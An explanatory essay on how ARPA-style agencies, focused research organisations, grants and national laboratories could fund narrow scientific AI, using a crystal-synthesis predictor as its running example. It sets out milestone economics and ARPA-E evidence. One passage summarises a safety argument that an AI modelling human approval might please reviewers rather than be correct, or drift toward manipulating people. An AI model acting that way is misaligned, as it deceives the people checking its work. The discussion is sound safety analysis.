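# ARPA-style agencies and focused research organisations as builders of domain-restricted scientific AI

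## The four funding forms and what restricted scientific AI means

An ARPA-style agency is a public funder that hires programme managers for a few years each and gives them wide authority to design, fund, redirect and stop technical programmes. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. The US government has since copied the form for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and the UK has its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A focused research organisation (FRO) is a nonprofit team that outside funders, many of them philanthropists, pay to build one tool, dataset or platform that a scientific field lacks. Like an ARPA programme, it works for a fixed term towards stated goals.

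The other two forms, investigator grants and national laboratories, are more familiar. An investigator grant gives money to a researcher or laboratory for proposed work. Other scientists review the proposal, and the funder then manages the work lightly. A national laboratory is a permanent public institution with its own staff and large facilities. Any of the four forms can pay for artificial intelligence that works on scientific problems. Whether the two time-limited forms are better suited to AI tools confined to a technical subject depends on what "confined" means and on how tools are handled under each form once they are funded.

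### Three strengths of restriction

Software can propose new crystals far faster than chemists can try to make them, so chemists would want a program that predicts which ones can be made. Given a proposed structure, it would return the probability that a laboratory could produce it. Such a program could count as domain-restricted AI in a weak sense, a stronger one or a very strict one.

In the weak sense, the restriction applies to output, so the program can return only answers to its technical task. A team could build such a program by taking a general-purpose model, meaning a large model trained on broad human-produced data, and setting it up to accept a crystal structure and return one number. Users would see a narrow tool, but the model would still contain whatever it learned from novels, news and forum arguments.

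A data restriction applies earlier, during training. The developers use only material from the technical subject, here crystal structures and records of attempts to make them. This excludes unrelated text such as novels, but the data still contains some information about people, because the record of known crystals reflects what chemists found interesting, affordable or fashionable enough to attempt.

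The strictest sense also requires that someone, preferably an outsider, search the finished program for any model of human beings or of the program itself and find none. A funder can check an output restriction by looking at the interface, and a data restriction by auditing the training files. Checking that the program contains no such models requires experiments on it, and a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, since the tester may have searched badly.

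*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, makes the case for systems that know only their domain and have no model of people. Both researchers were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their main worry was that a system that has learned what people approve of is harder to check, because its designs may look good to a human reviewer only because it is good at pleasing reviewers. A system that knows only its domain cannot do this, so a design that looks good is better evidence of a good design. They also worried that a bug in a system with an accurate psychological model of people could leave it close to one that manipulates them, whereas a bug in a puzzle-solver seems less likely to produce the worst outcomes.

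They did not claim that these arguments settle the matter. They conceded that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them, and that a system is harder to put to good use if it has no idea what people want. Another objection is that human supervision of a system's reasoning tends to teach it about its supervisors, so a ban on human models may also rule out a useful safeguard. Their argument was about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with very broad abilities, and specifically about models of humans, so it does not cover the condition about self-models.

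The objection about usefulness is fairly weak for the crystal predictor, because a chemist can state the task without describing anybody's preferences. The argument about checking is also weaker here, because chemists can test the prediction in a furnace, and pleasing a reviewer doesn't change the result. That argument is stronger where people judge the output by reading it, as with a proposed theory or an experimental plan.

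The agencies seldom use the term "domain-restricted" or anything like it. In its budget request, *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), ARPA-H proposes to advance "trustworthy AI". ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes a call for "AI Scientists", systems that plan and run real experiments. ARIA funded 12 projects, ranging from neurosymbolic models (neural networks joined to explicit rules) to vision-language systems for robots. Vision-language systems usually learn from broad collections of human images and text, so an AI system built for science may not be restricted even in its training data.

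### ARPA-style agencies

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identified four features that DARPA and ARPA-E share: a flexible organisation, programmes that managers design from the bottom up, managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and active management against technical milestones. A milestone is a stated technical result, usually with a number and a date. Managers typically come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and leave after three to five years. Both agencies can hire outside civil service rules and use "other transaction" agreements, which let them write their own contract terms where the standard ones don't fit. Azoulay and colleagues thought this form suited young technologies that existing funders neglect.

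Suppose a materials chemist takes leave from her university to become a programme manager. She decides that nobody can tell which crystals are worth trying, designs a three-year programme around the problem and gets approval from her office director and the agency's director. She publishes a funding call, the document in which a funder states what it will pay for and how it will judge proposals, and picks six teams, which agree to milestones. By month eighteen, say, each team's software must make correct predictions for eight in ten crystals it was not trained on. The manager then makes a go/no-go decision, a planned point at which the funder continues or stops a project according to its results. Two teams miss the target, so she ends their funding and gives the money to the strongest of the others. If a company releases a better predictor in the meantime, she can change the goal.

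The agency has no plans to maintain the software in year six, and the programme manager has probably left by then. The teams need a company, a foundation or a public body to take it over, a step known as transition. Some agencies help with this. According to ARPA-E's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its programmes last about three years each, and it employs technology-to-market advisers who help successful teams find a commercial path; a separate scheme pays for scaling up technologies that ARPA-E has already funded. ARPA-H likewise intends its results for the commercial market or for further investment by venture capital and private equity firms. These routes make sense for a battery or a cancer test, but free software for academic chemists may have many users and no buyers.

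How strictly DARPA manages projects has varied. Azoulay and colleagues report that it gave researchers more discretion in the 1990s, and that Tony Tether, director from 2001, made more use of dated go/no-go milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them. DARPA's share of funding for academic researchers fell by half in the same period. A result from one decade of DARPA is therefore weak evidence about another decade.

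Before a programme starts, its manager has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for judging proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight of them. For the crystal programme they would go roughly like this:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon? To tell a chemist which crystals are worth trying.
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short? They calculate whether a crystal would be stable, which doesn't reveal whether there is a route to making it.
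3. What is new, and why should it work? The teams will train on failed attempts as well as successes.
4. Who would care? Battery and semiconductor researchers, among others.
5. What could go wrong? Laboratories may have kept poor records of their failures.
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams"? At the end, an outside laboratory tries to make a hundred crystals that the program has ranked.

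The last question is especially important because its answer becomes the project's milestones. None of the eight concerns how narrow the tool should be, so a proposal to adapt a general-purpose model could pass as easily as one to train on crystals alone. The list can also change. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024), a copy of the health agency's version, includes a ninth question about cost, accessibility and equitable access.

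The four agencies differ in age and purpose. DARPA began as a response to Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprise, and Azoulay and colleagues quote its later mission as "to make pivotal investments in breakthrough technologies". Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Its mission is to turn scientific discoveries into energy technologies that industry is unlikely to back alone, with a current emphasis on reliable power. Congress established ARPA-H within the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in March 2022, according to the American Association of Immunologists' position statement *Biomedical Research Funding* (2025). Its mission is to accelerate better health outcomes for all Americans. ARIA is based on a 2022 act and was formally established on 26 January 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. Its purpose is to "unlock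 scientific and technological breakthroughs that benefit everyone".

| Agency | Previous budget | Latest full-year budget | Requested or planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.41bn (FY2025) | $4.79bn (FY2026) | $5.04bn (FY2027) |
| ARPA-E | $460m (FY2025) | $350m (FY2026) | $200m (FY2027) |
| ARPA-H | $1.5bn (FY2025) | $1.5bn (FY2026) | $945m (FY2027) |
| ARIA | £184m (2025–26) | £220m (2026–27) | £300m (2027–28) |

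DARPA's figures come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research budget of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The FY2026 sum includes $467 million from a separate law, Public Law 119-21, and is $4.32 billion without it. ARIA's figures, which reach £400 million in 2029–30, come from the spending plans of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

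The White House's budget requests for the US agencies are a poor guide to what Congress will approve. For FY2026, too, the White House requested $945 million for ARPA-H, but Congress gave it $1.5 billion. The federal government is now running at largely FY2026 levels under a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December 2026, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

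Individual awards are small compared with these totals. ARPA-E has awarded more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, or about $2.5 million each, according to a National Academies review summarised in E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. ARIA has committed over £500 million and supports more than 200 teams, or roughly £2.5 million a team.

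### Focused research organisations

If the chemist goes to Convergent Research instead, she ends up running an organisation. Convergent is a US nonprofit that has launched FROs since 2021, after a policy paper proposed the idea. It does not fund them itself. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, it matches would-be founders with donors and, once a donor shows interest, helps the founders write a long technical proposal with specific milestones and a plan for handing over the results. Outside experts usually help review the proposal. Convergent also consults experts on risks to society and has turned down three or four ideas because of them.

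Convergent would first ask why her university laboratory can't do the job, since it wants projects to go to existing institutions wherever possible. She could reasonably answer that the most valuable thing she could build is a large record of failed syntheses, and few journals want to publish failures. She also needs software engineers at industry wages, which Convergent considers hard to arrange in an academic laboratory. So she sets up a new nonprofit to run one project for about five years. She and her team manage it day to day, but donors also have some influence, because those who join an anchor donor can make their gifts contingent on adequate progress.

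In the later years the team works on getting the tool into use. It might release the data openly, license the program to a company or start a new organisation to maintain it, and in every case Convergent keeps research use free for academics and nonprofits. Most scientific software gets less planning for what happens when the project ends, though the plan still depends on someone agreeing to take the tool over. Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs, or roughly $35 million each. This is a rough upper figure, since some of the money presumably pays for Convergent's own staff.

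### Grants and national laboratories

With an investigator grant, the chemist keeps control of her idea. A panel of other scientists ranks her proposal against others, and if it is funded, she builds the predictor with one or two doctoral students. She can change her method halfway through, largely without asking permission, and no programme manager will stop her at month eighteen for getting seven crystals in ten right instead of eight. After a few years the grant runs out and the student graduates. The code stays online but works only until one of its dependencies changes. To maintain it she needs another grant, and reviewers tend to prefer funding new ideas to maintaining old ones.

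The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* reports that nearly 83% of the NIH budget goes to outside institutions through grants, contracts and other awards. At that share, about $39 billion of the $47.3 billion FY2024 budget went through this route, roughly eight times DARPA's budget.

At a national laboratory, the predictor would begin as a proposal from a staff scientist to her managers, who have to fit it into the laboratory's mission and its parent department's budget. She has colleagues with X-ray sources and supercomputers on site. If the managers like the result, permanent staff can maintain it for decades, which none of the other forms is designed to offer. The drawback is speed. Convergent credits national laboratories with pivotal, expensive projects but says that they respond slowly to new opportunities and that launching a project there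 means influencing a large bureaucracy. Convergent raises money for an alternative, so its view may be biased.

The four forms overlap. ARPA-E is one of Convergent's funders, and ARPA-H pays teams in universities, companies and government, so a university group may hold both a grant and an ARPA contract. The table's entries for grants and national laboratories describe the usual pattern, but individual awards vary widely.

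| Form | Duration | Who decides | Typical size | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-style agency | About three years for an ARPA-E programme | A temporary programme manager, with the director's approval | About $2.5m a project at ARPA-E | Teams look for a company, investor, foundation or public body |
| Focused research organisation | About five years | Founders and donors agree the plan; the founders run it | Roughly $35m an organisation | Open release, a licence or a new organisation |
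| Investigator grant | A few years, with a fresh proposal to continue | Peer reviewers choose; the researcher steers | One laboratory's project | The researcher seeks another grant or upkeep lapses |
| National laboratory | Permanent institution; projects last as long as their budget | Laboratory managers and the parent department | Varies; projects share staff and large facilities | Permanent staff can keep the tool running |

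## The theoretical case for time limits and milestones

A permanent laboratory can keep a tool running for decades and a three-year programme can't, so time-limited efforts need some other advantage. Supporters of ARPA-style agencies say that a funder who can stop or redirect projects wastes less money when nobody can predict which research will work. Supporters of FROs say that companies and universities both neglect certain useful tools, and that building them takes a dedicated organisation. Neither argument is about AI, and it's not obvious how far each applies to a program that predicts crystals or checks proofs.

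### Where the ARPA form should work

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits fields with a measurable mission, a young technology and a market that is poor at bringing new technology to users, rather than research in general. They drew these conditions mostly from DARPA and ARPA-E, and concede that good evidence on the model's successes and failures is hard to find. One great success can justify many failures, and such successes are too rare to count within a few years. The conditions are therefore closer to an informed proposal than to a finding.

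A mission, in their sense, starts from a technology that someone wants and works backwards to the research it needs. It also has to break down into goals that the funder can measure. For example, a team had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to get any funding from ARPA-E's 2010 programme on grid batteries. The BRAIN Initiative at the NIH is probably a poor fit, because it aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain and nobody can measure that understanding.

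Progress on many scientific AI tools is easy to measure. A funder can count how many of a model's recommended crystals a laboratory managed to make. It can also count the theorems in a proof assistant, which is software that lets mathematicians write statements and proofs that a program can check. Progress is harder to measure for a system that suggests interesting hypotheses, because there is no unit for how interesting a hypothesis is. Even when progress is measurable, a tool can meet its targets without serving the funder's mission. If the aim is better batteries, a predictor could reach every target while battery chemists ignore it.

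The condition about young technology uses the S-curve, which Azoulay and colleagues take from a 1986 work by Foster. The curve plots a technology's performance against the research effort put into it. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. For the crystal predictor, the first £5m of work might raise accuracy from 50% to 55%, the next £5m to 75%, and a third £5m only to 80%. A "nascent" S-curve is one near its start, when the technology exists and could get much better but few people have explored it. This excludes basic research with no technology in view, such as high-energy physics, and small improvements to a mature product.

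Whether scientific AI is near the start of its S-curve depends on which technology is meant. Neural networks as a whole are well past that point. Predicting whether a laboratory can make a given crystal may be near it, particularly if nobody has trained a model on failed attempts. But general-purpose models, which have their own curve, could overtake the specialised predictor before its progress speeds up. The project would then have wasted its money despite meeting the condition of starting early on the curve, because that condition covers only the technology itself. Programme managers also find it hard to know whether to be patient or give up, because slow progress at the bottom of a curve looks much like slow progress at the top.

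The market condition concerns the path from a working prototype to a product in use. In energy, a new technology may need a lot of capital to demonstrate, and it has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale. In defence, secrecy rules can prevent a firm from selling its invention elsewhere. The path is smoother in pharmaceuticals, where a start-up can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a larger company. By this reasoning, AI that designs drugs needs an ARPA programme less than AI that helps mathematicians. The crystal predictor is somewhere in between, because a battery maker might pay for it but most academic chemists wouldn't.

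### Tools that everyone may use

The main argument for FROs is that some tools have many users but few buyers. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be stopped from using. Free software and open data nearly fit this definition.

Suppose the crystal predictor is worth £5,000 a year to each of 4,000 laboratories, or £20m a year in total, but only 400 of them can afford that price. A company charging £5,000 would collect £2m a year, a poor return if the program cost £20m to build, and would shut out 3,600 laboratories that it could have served at almost no extra cost. If the company gave the program away, it would reach every laboratory but earn nothing. An investor would turn down both plans, even though the program would be worth as much to science within a year as it cost to build.

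*Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) argued that universities, companies, national laboratories and agencies such as DARPA were all inefficient at solving certain problems of this kind. Marblestone later co-founded Convergent. The Federation of American Scientists describes the output of FROs as "neither profitable nor publishable", and holds that the profit motive precludes public goods altogether, which is too strong. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick) reports that the price of reading a million letters of DNA dropped from more than $5,000 to under one cent in twenty years, and partly credits industry, along with the Human Genome Project and academic discovery. It claims only that venture capital and industry have poor incentives to make research tools that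 are also widely accessible.

These writers promote FROs, so it helps that some support for their claim about investors comes from people who study finance. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, are concerned that only a very narrow band of innovations meets the requirements of institutional venture investors. They are writing about technological change in general and do not argue for FROs. Convergent Research itself advises founders to choose a start-up if one could do the job without severely changing its mission, because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science.

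The public-goods argument justifies funding from a government or a donor, but it doesn't justify choosing an FRO over a grant or a national laboratory, both of which can pay for free tools. Supporters of FROs need a further argument about teamwork. ARIA (2026), which has backed the first UK FROs, says that current systems aren't designed for highly coordinated, engineering-heavy work. Convergent looked for problems that 10 to 30 full-time staff could solve in three to seven years for $20m to $50m. Building a large record of failed syntheses, collected from dozens of laboratories and cleaned by engineers, might need that many people, but training a predictor on an existing database probably doesn't.

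The argument is also not a reason for the organisation to close. Maintaining free software is a public good too, and companies have no more reason to pay for it after the FRO ends than they had before. Supporters answer that an FRO exists to remove one bottleneck and then hand over the result. Marblestone and Gamick guess that 100 to 200 missing capabilities suit the FRO model, and a permanent institution for each would be expensive.

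*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Reinhardt, 2022) takes nearly the opposite view. Reinhardt argues that donors want a legacy, so they hesitate to support research that ends when they stop paying. He wanted the US government to adopt the best independent research organisations and give each $50m a year indefinitely. Convergent's funding of almost $400m suggests that some donors will pay for organisations with an end date. Reinhardt's plan is still better for tools that thousands of people use but nobody buys, because it includes money for the years after the tool is built.

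### What a decision point is worth

Stopping failing projects early can lower the cost of each success. Suppose each project costs £20m and has a 20% chance of success, so a funder spends an average of £100m per success. Now suppose the funder holds a go/no-go decision, or gate, after the first £5m, which stops 75% of the doomed projects and none of the good ones. Out of every 100 projects, all 20 good ones and 20 of the 80 doomed ones continue. The average cost per project falls to £11m (£5m plus 40% of the remaining £15m), and the cost per success falls to £55m.

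Real gates will also stop some good projects. If this one stops a quarter of them, each success costs about £68m. If it stops a share *f* of them, the cost per success in millions of pounds is (11 − 3*f*) / (0.2 × (1 − *f*)), which reaches £100m when *f* is 9/17, or about 53%. A gate that catches most of the doomed projects can therefore save money even if it also stops nearly half of the good ones.

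The case for a gate is stronger when outside progress could make a tool redundant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, before the gate, somebody else releases something that does so. Without a gate, the funder still spends £20m a project, but only 10% of projects produce a useful tool, so each useful tool costs £200m. With a gate that also stops redundant projects, the average cost falls to £8m a project, or £80m per useful tool. Specialised AI faces this risk, and ARIA has already cancelled one strand of its work in the area.

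| Case | Average cost per project | Chance of a useful tool | Cost per useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | £20m | 20% | £100m |
| Gate stops 75% of doomed projects | £11m | 20% | £55m |
| Gate also stops a quarter of good ones | £10.25m | 15% | £68m |
| Outside progress, no gate | £20m | 10% | £200m |
| Outside progress, gate checks whether the tool is still needed | £8m | 10% | £80m |
| Outside progress, gate checks only the technical result | £11m | 10% | £110m |

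The last row of the table shows a weakness of milestones set at the start. A project can meet its accuracy target at month eighteen even though nobody needs the tool any more. To get the £80m figure, the funder must check at the gate whether the tool is still worth finishing and be free to stop a team that has done everything it promised.

In economics, a real option is the ability to delay, abandon, expand or switch a project once more is known. Azoulay and colleagues cite work on company research which finds that managers should keep more flexibility as the payoffs become less certain. They also think that gates make it safer to choose controversial projects in the first place. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average review score alone. Programme managers could take those risks partly because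 they could stop projects later, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. But ARPA-E extended budgets and schedules more often than it cut them. None of this proves that the agency cut the right projects, which would need statistical tests.

The calculations also depend on teams behaving the same way whether or not a gate is coming, and there are good theoretical reasons to doubt that they do.

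### How milestones change what researchers do

Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models someone who chooses between a familiar method and a new one over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new method is less likely to work at first, but a success would show that it's the better one.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one works 40% of the time at first and 90% of the time after an initial success. Over two periods, someone who sticks to the familiar method expects one success. Someone who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and goes back if it doesn't expects 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06. Exploring is worthwhile, although it makes an early failure more likely.

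In Manso's model, a funder pays a researcher but cannot see which method she uses. Paying for success in the first period encourages her to choose the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed then. The cheapest contract that gets her to try a new method pays nothing for an early success, but pays for two successes in a row or for a success after a failure. If the new method is unlikely enough to succeed, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because failure is then good evidence that she tried it.

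An accuracy target at month eighteen works much like a payment for early success. If a team will lose its funding unless it gets eight in ten crystals right, it will probably choose a method it already knows can come close over a more unusual one that needs two years to show results. Suppose this caution cuts the chance of success in the staged example from 20% to 10%. Each success then costs about £99m even if the gate never stops a good project, so nearly all of the saving disappears.

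In Manso's model, the threat of losing support discourages both slacking and risk-taking, and either effect can be stronger. The threat helps if the new method is not much more trouble for the researcher than the familiar one. Manso also finds that exploration needs timely feedback and a long-term commitment from the funder. An ARPA programme with quarterly reviews supplies the feedback, but it is less good at supplying the commitment, because a manager who is free to change the goal halfway has trouble promising long-term support. For exploration, a series of short contracts always costs the funder more than one long contract, and in some cases short contracts can't produce it at all.

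There is some experimental support. Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental* found that people doing a laboratory task innovated more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they received standard performance pay or fixed wages. A secure salary at a national laboratory therefore isn't obviously the best way to encourage innovation either. However, a short laboratory task is very different from three years of research.

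Azoulay and colleagues answer Manso's objection by arguing that in an ARPA programme the programme manager does the exploring, rather than the individual teams. The manager picks an unusual problem, funds several approaches and accepts that some will fail. This is a reasonable answer for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't help a single team that has a good but slow idea, and it depends on the manager's own incentives. Manso's contract combines tolerance of failure with a reward for long-term success, and programme managers seem to get mostly the tolerance. Designing a programme at ARPA-E can take up to 18 months of a three-year term, so a manager may leave before her projects finish. Azoulay and colleagues note that the programme's results don't necessarily affect her next job, which they regard as an accountability problem.

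A separate problem would remain even if researchers loved taking risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work. Their best-known example is teachers' pay. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores say that they will teach what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when the critics are right. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best rate of reward for the measured one is:

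α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

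If the tasks don't compete for effort, C₁₂ is zero and the unmeasured task drops out of the formula. Suppose instead that C₁₂ is half of C₂₂ and the measurement is perfect. With B₁ at 10, competition between the tasks lowers the best reward from 10 to 6 if B₂ is 8, and to zero if B₂ is 20. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed payment with no bonus is best when effort can move freely between the tasks, the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the worker will do a fair amount unprompted.

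For the crystal predictor, the measured task is predicting test crystals accurately. The unmeasured work includes cleaning the data, writing documentation and making the program usable by strangers. Keeping the AI inside its domain, in the strict sense, is also hard to measure. An accuracy milestone gives a team a reason to start from a general-purpose model if that would add three points of accuracy.

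Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests two remedies. When an employer can't measure something, it can restrict what the worker may do. A funder could forbid training data from outside the subject, which would secure the data restriction but not the strict kind. The employer can also split the job, giving strong incentives to the people whose work it can measure and steady pay to the rest. An ARPA programme could pay teams to build predictors while a national laboratory looks after the data. An FRO does both kinds of work itself, which may partly explain why Convergent's FROs have moved away from rigid milestones.

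### Which tools suit milestones

A clear test is the most important property, because the saving in the staged example depends on the gate separating good projects from doomed ones. A furnace provides a clear test of a crystal, and a proof checker provides one of a proof, though the checker can't confirm that the statement is the one the mathematician intended. The test also has to be informative early. If a model's accuracy stays low until it has most of its data, a gate after a quarter of the spending will stop good and bad projects almost at random.

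A task is separable if a team can finish it alone and someone else can take on the parts that aren't measured. Training a predictor on a public database is separable. Building a record of failed syntheses is harder to separate, since it depends on other laboratories sharing their notebooks. The obvious milestone, the number of entries, is also a bad one, because a team that has to deliver 100,000 entries by month eighteen can do so by accepting poor ones.

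It matters that a project has a known end, because its funding will stop. Fuchs's slides, *ARPA*, list "Not Sustaining the Technology" as part of how ARPA programmes work. That is fine if the aim is a new battery material, because chemists no longer need the predictive model in the same way once they have the material. A software library or database has no such end point. Milestone-based funding can pay to build one, but someone with longer funding has to maintain it.

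| Tool | Clear test | Separable task | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor for one class of battery crystals | Yes, in a furnace | Yes, if the data exist | Yes, when a good material exists |
| Library of proofs in a proof assistant | Yes, by program | Mostly, theorem by theorem | No, it needs upkeep |
| Record of failed syntheses | For size, not for quality | No, other laboratories hold the data | No |
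| System that proposes new theories | No | No | No |

Milestones suit the battery predictor best and the theory-proposing system least. The theory-proposing system seems better suited to the long, patient funding that Manso's model supports.

Fast outside progress strengthens the case for a gate somewhat. If there is a 50% chance that someone else makes the tool redundant, a funder whose gate wrongly stops a quarter of the good projects still spends about £102m per useful tool, against £200m with no gate. The advantage disappears only if the gate stops about 65% of the good projects. Even a tool with a poor test might then justify a decision point, but the funder would need only the right to stop, not a numerical target.

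## Statistical comparisons of ARPA funding and grants

Economists have tested the case for milestones and go/no-go decisions mostly on ARPA-E, which has been more open with researchers than DARPA. Most of the statistics therefore concern energy projects that began between 2009 and 2015, before ARPA-H or ARIA existed. DARPA rarely lets researchers see its internal records, and Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics, Roland and Shiman, who had ever gained access to its archives. Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study in which Colatat used outside data and found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies.

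### Papers and patents

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined what the agency had produced in its first six years. Anna Goldstein, a consultant to the study committee, compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the US Department of Energy. The Office of Science funds basic research, and its university awards are the department's nearest equivalent to investigator grants. The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds applied work, mostly on existing lines of technology.

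| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

ARPA-E's awards were larger than the Office of Science's and ran slightly longer. After Goldstein adjusted for award size, length, year and recipient type, awards from the two produced papers at the same rate. ARPA-E awards were still about three times as likely as EERE awards to lead to a paper. ARPA-E's patents also contained more claims on average than those of either office.

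ARPA-E's tie with the Office of Science on papers is more informative than its lead on patents. The lead is unsurprising, because ARPA-E funds new technology and the Office of Science isn't trying to produce patents. The tie is evidence against the idea that milestones push researchers away from publishable science, because if they did, ARPA-E should have fallen behind on papers.

ARPA-E patents took four years on average to arrive, but most of the projects had been running for less time than that when the patents were counted. Goldstein also left out projects led by national laboratories, so the comparison can't help anyone choose between an ARPA programme and a national laboratory.

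*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2017) examined which of nearly 4,000 awards produced both a paper and a patent. The department made these awards to outside organisations, mainly businesses and universities, from 2010 to 2015. The odds of producing both were at least five times higher for ARPA-E's awards than for similar awards from the rest of the department. ITIF (2018), a US technology policy think tank, reported this as "five times more likely", which isn't quite the same, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of ordinary awards produced both, the odds would be 2 to 98, and five times those odds is 10 to 98, or a chance of about 9%. The difference is small here because so few awards produce both.

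These two analyses shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because Goldstein worked on both and the awards must overlap heavily. She and Michael Kearney were consultants to the National Academies committee, and Pierre Azoulay and Erica Fuchs were members. The four later wrote the paper that sets out when the ARPA model should work. They are open about this, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but a handful of people produced most of the statistical evidence on ARPA-E, which is also most of the evidence on ARPA-style agencies.

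### Selection bias

A larger problem is that ARPA-E chooses whom to fund. Suppose 200 teams apply to an agency, 60 of them strong and 140 weak. A strong team has a 50% chance of producing a patent and a weak team has a 10% chance, whether or not they receive an award. The agency is good at spotting strong teams, so its 50 awards go to 40 strong teams and 10 weak ones. The funded teams produce 21 patents, a rate of 42%. The 150 rejected teams, 20 of them strong, produce 23 patents, or about 15%. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that an award nearly triples a team's chance of a patent.

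This is selection bias, a difference between funded and unfunded groups that comes from how the funder chose them. A lottery would remove it. If the agency drew its 50 winners at random, it would fund about 15 strong teams and 35 weak ones, and if the award had no effect, winners and losers would both produce patents at a rate of about 22%. Any gap beyond chance would be the effect of the award.

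ARPA-E doesn't award grants at random, so researchers have to approximate a random comparison of funded and unfunded teams. They can adjust for what they know about the teams beforehand, such as earlier patents. This works well if earlier patents are a good measure of a team's strength, but not if the agency chooses teams using information the researchers lack. Researchers can also compare teams that barely won with teams that barely lost, since these should be similar. That is difficult at ARPA-E because programme managers don't fund everyone above a set score.

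### Start-ups

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 1,287 US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The rest were companies that ARPA-E had rejected, companies with EERE funding and other start-ups. The rejected group contained only "encouraged" applicants, whose projects ARPA-E had listed on its website so that others might take an interest. These companies were probably better than the average rejected applicant, but the group was still not limited to those that had narrowly missed funding.

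The companies that won ARPA-E awards were already ahead of those that were rejected. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had raised venture capital and 56% had filed a patent, compared with 18% and 38% of the rejected companies. From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about four times the rate of other start-ups of the same age and type. After the researchers also adjusted for earlier patents and venture capital, the ratio fell to about two, and in a smaller sample of closely matched companies it was between 1.5 and 3.2. Nobody knows how much of the remaining difference came from qualities that only ARPA-E's staff could see.

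Two other comparisons make it a little less likely that selection alone explains the difference. Rejected applicants were no more inventive than ordinary clean-technology start-ups, so ARPA-E's applicants weren't unusually good at patenting. Companies with EERE money had no advantage either, which suggests that public money alone doesn't explain the difference. But neither comparison rules out that ARPA-E's managers picked companies that would have patented more anyway.

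Picking promising projects could also be valuable. Goldstein and colleagues point out that even industry experts and venture capitalists find it hard to predict which technical projects will succeed. If ARPA-E can do so, the public gains when the chosen companies couldn't have paid for the research otherwise, but gains much less when investors would have funded it anyway. A government deciding whether to copy ARPA-E would also need to consider whether the new agency could hire managers with the same judgment.

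The results for business success are weaker. Goldstein and colleagues measured venture capital raised by 2017, survival to 2019, and whether the start-up had been acquired or gone public. On all three, ARPA-E's companies did about as well as similar start-ups. The uncertainty is large because there were only 25 ARPA-E companies. In the matched sample, they might have raised anything from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital. Rejected applicants did much worse, raising roughly a tenth as much as other start-ups. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with risky, expensive plans and its awards help the winners catch up, or perhaps its managers avoided the companies that were going to fail.

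ARPA-E objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university projects, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The objection is fair because the study covered only companies that existed when they won their awards, so it missed this route to market. The National Academies counted 20 companies that formed after ARPA-E funding, all of them from universities. The omission alone doesn't show whether those companies did better.

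### How programme managers choose

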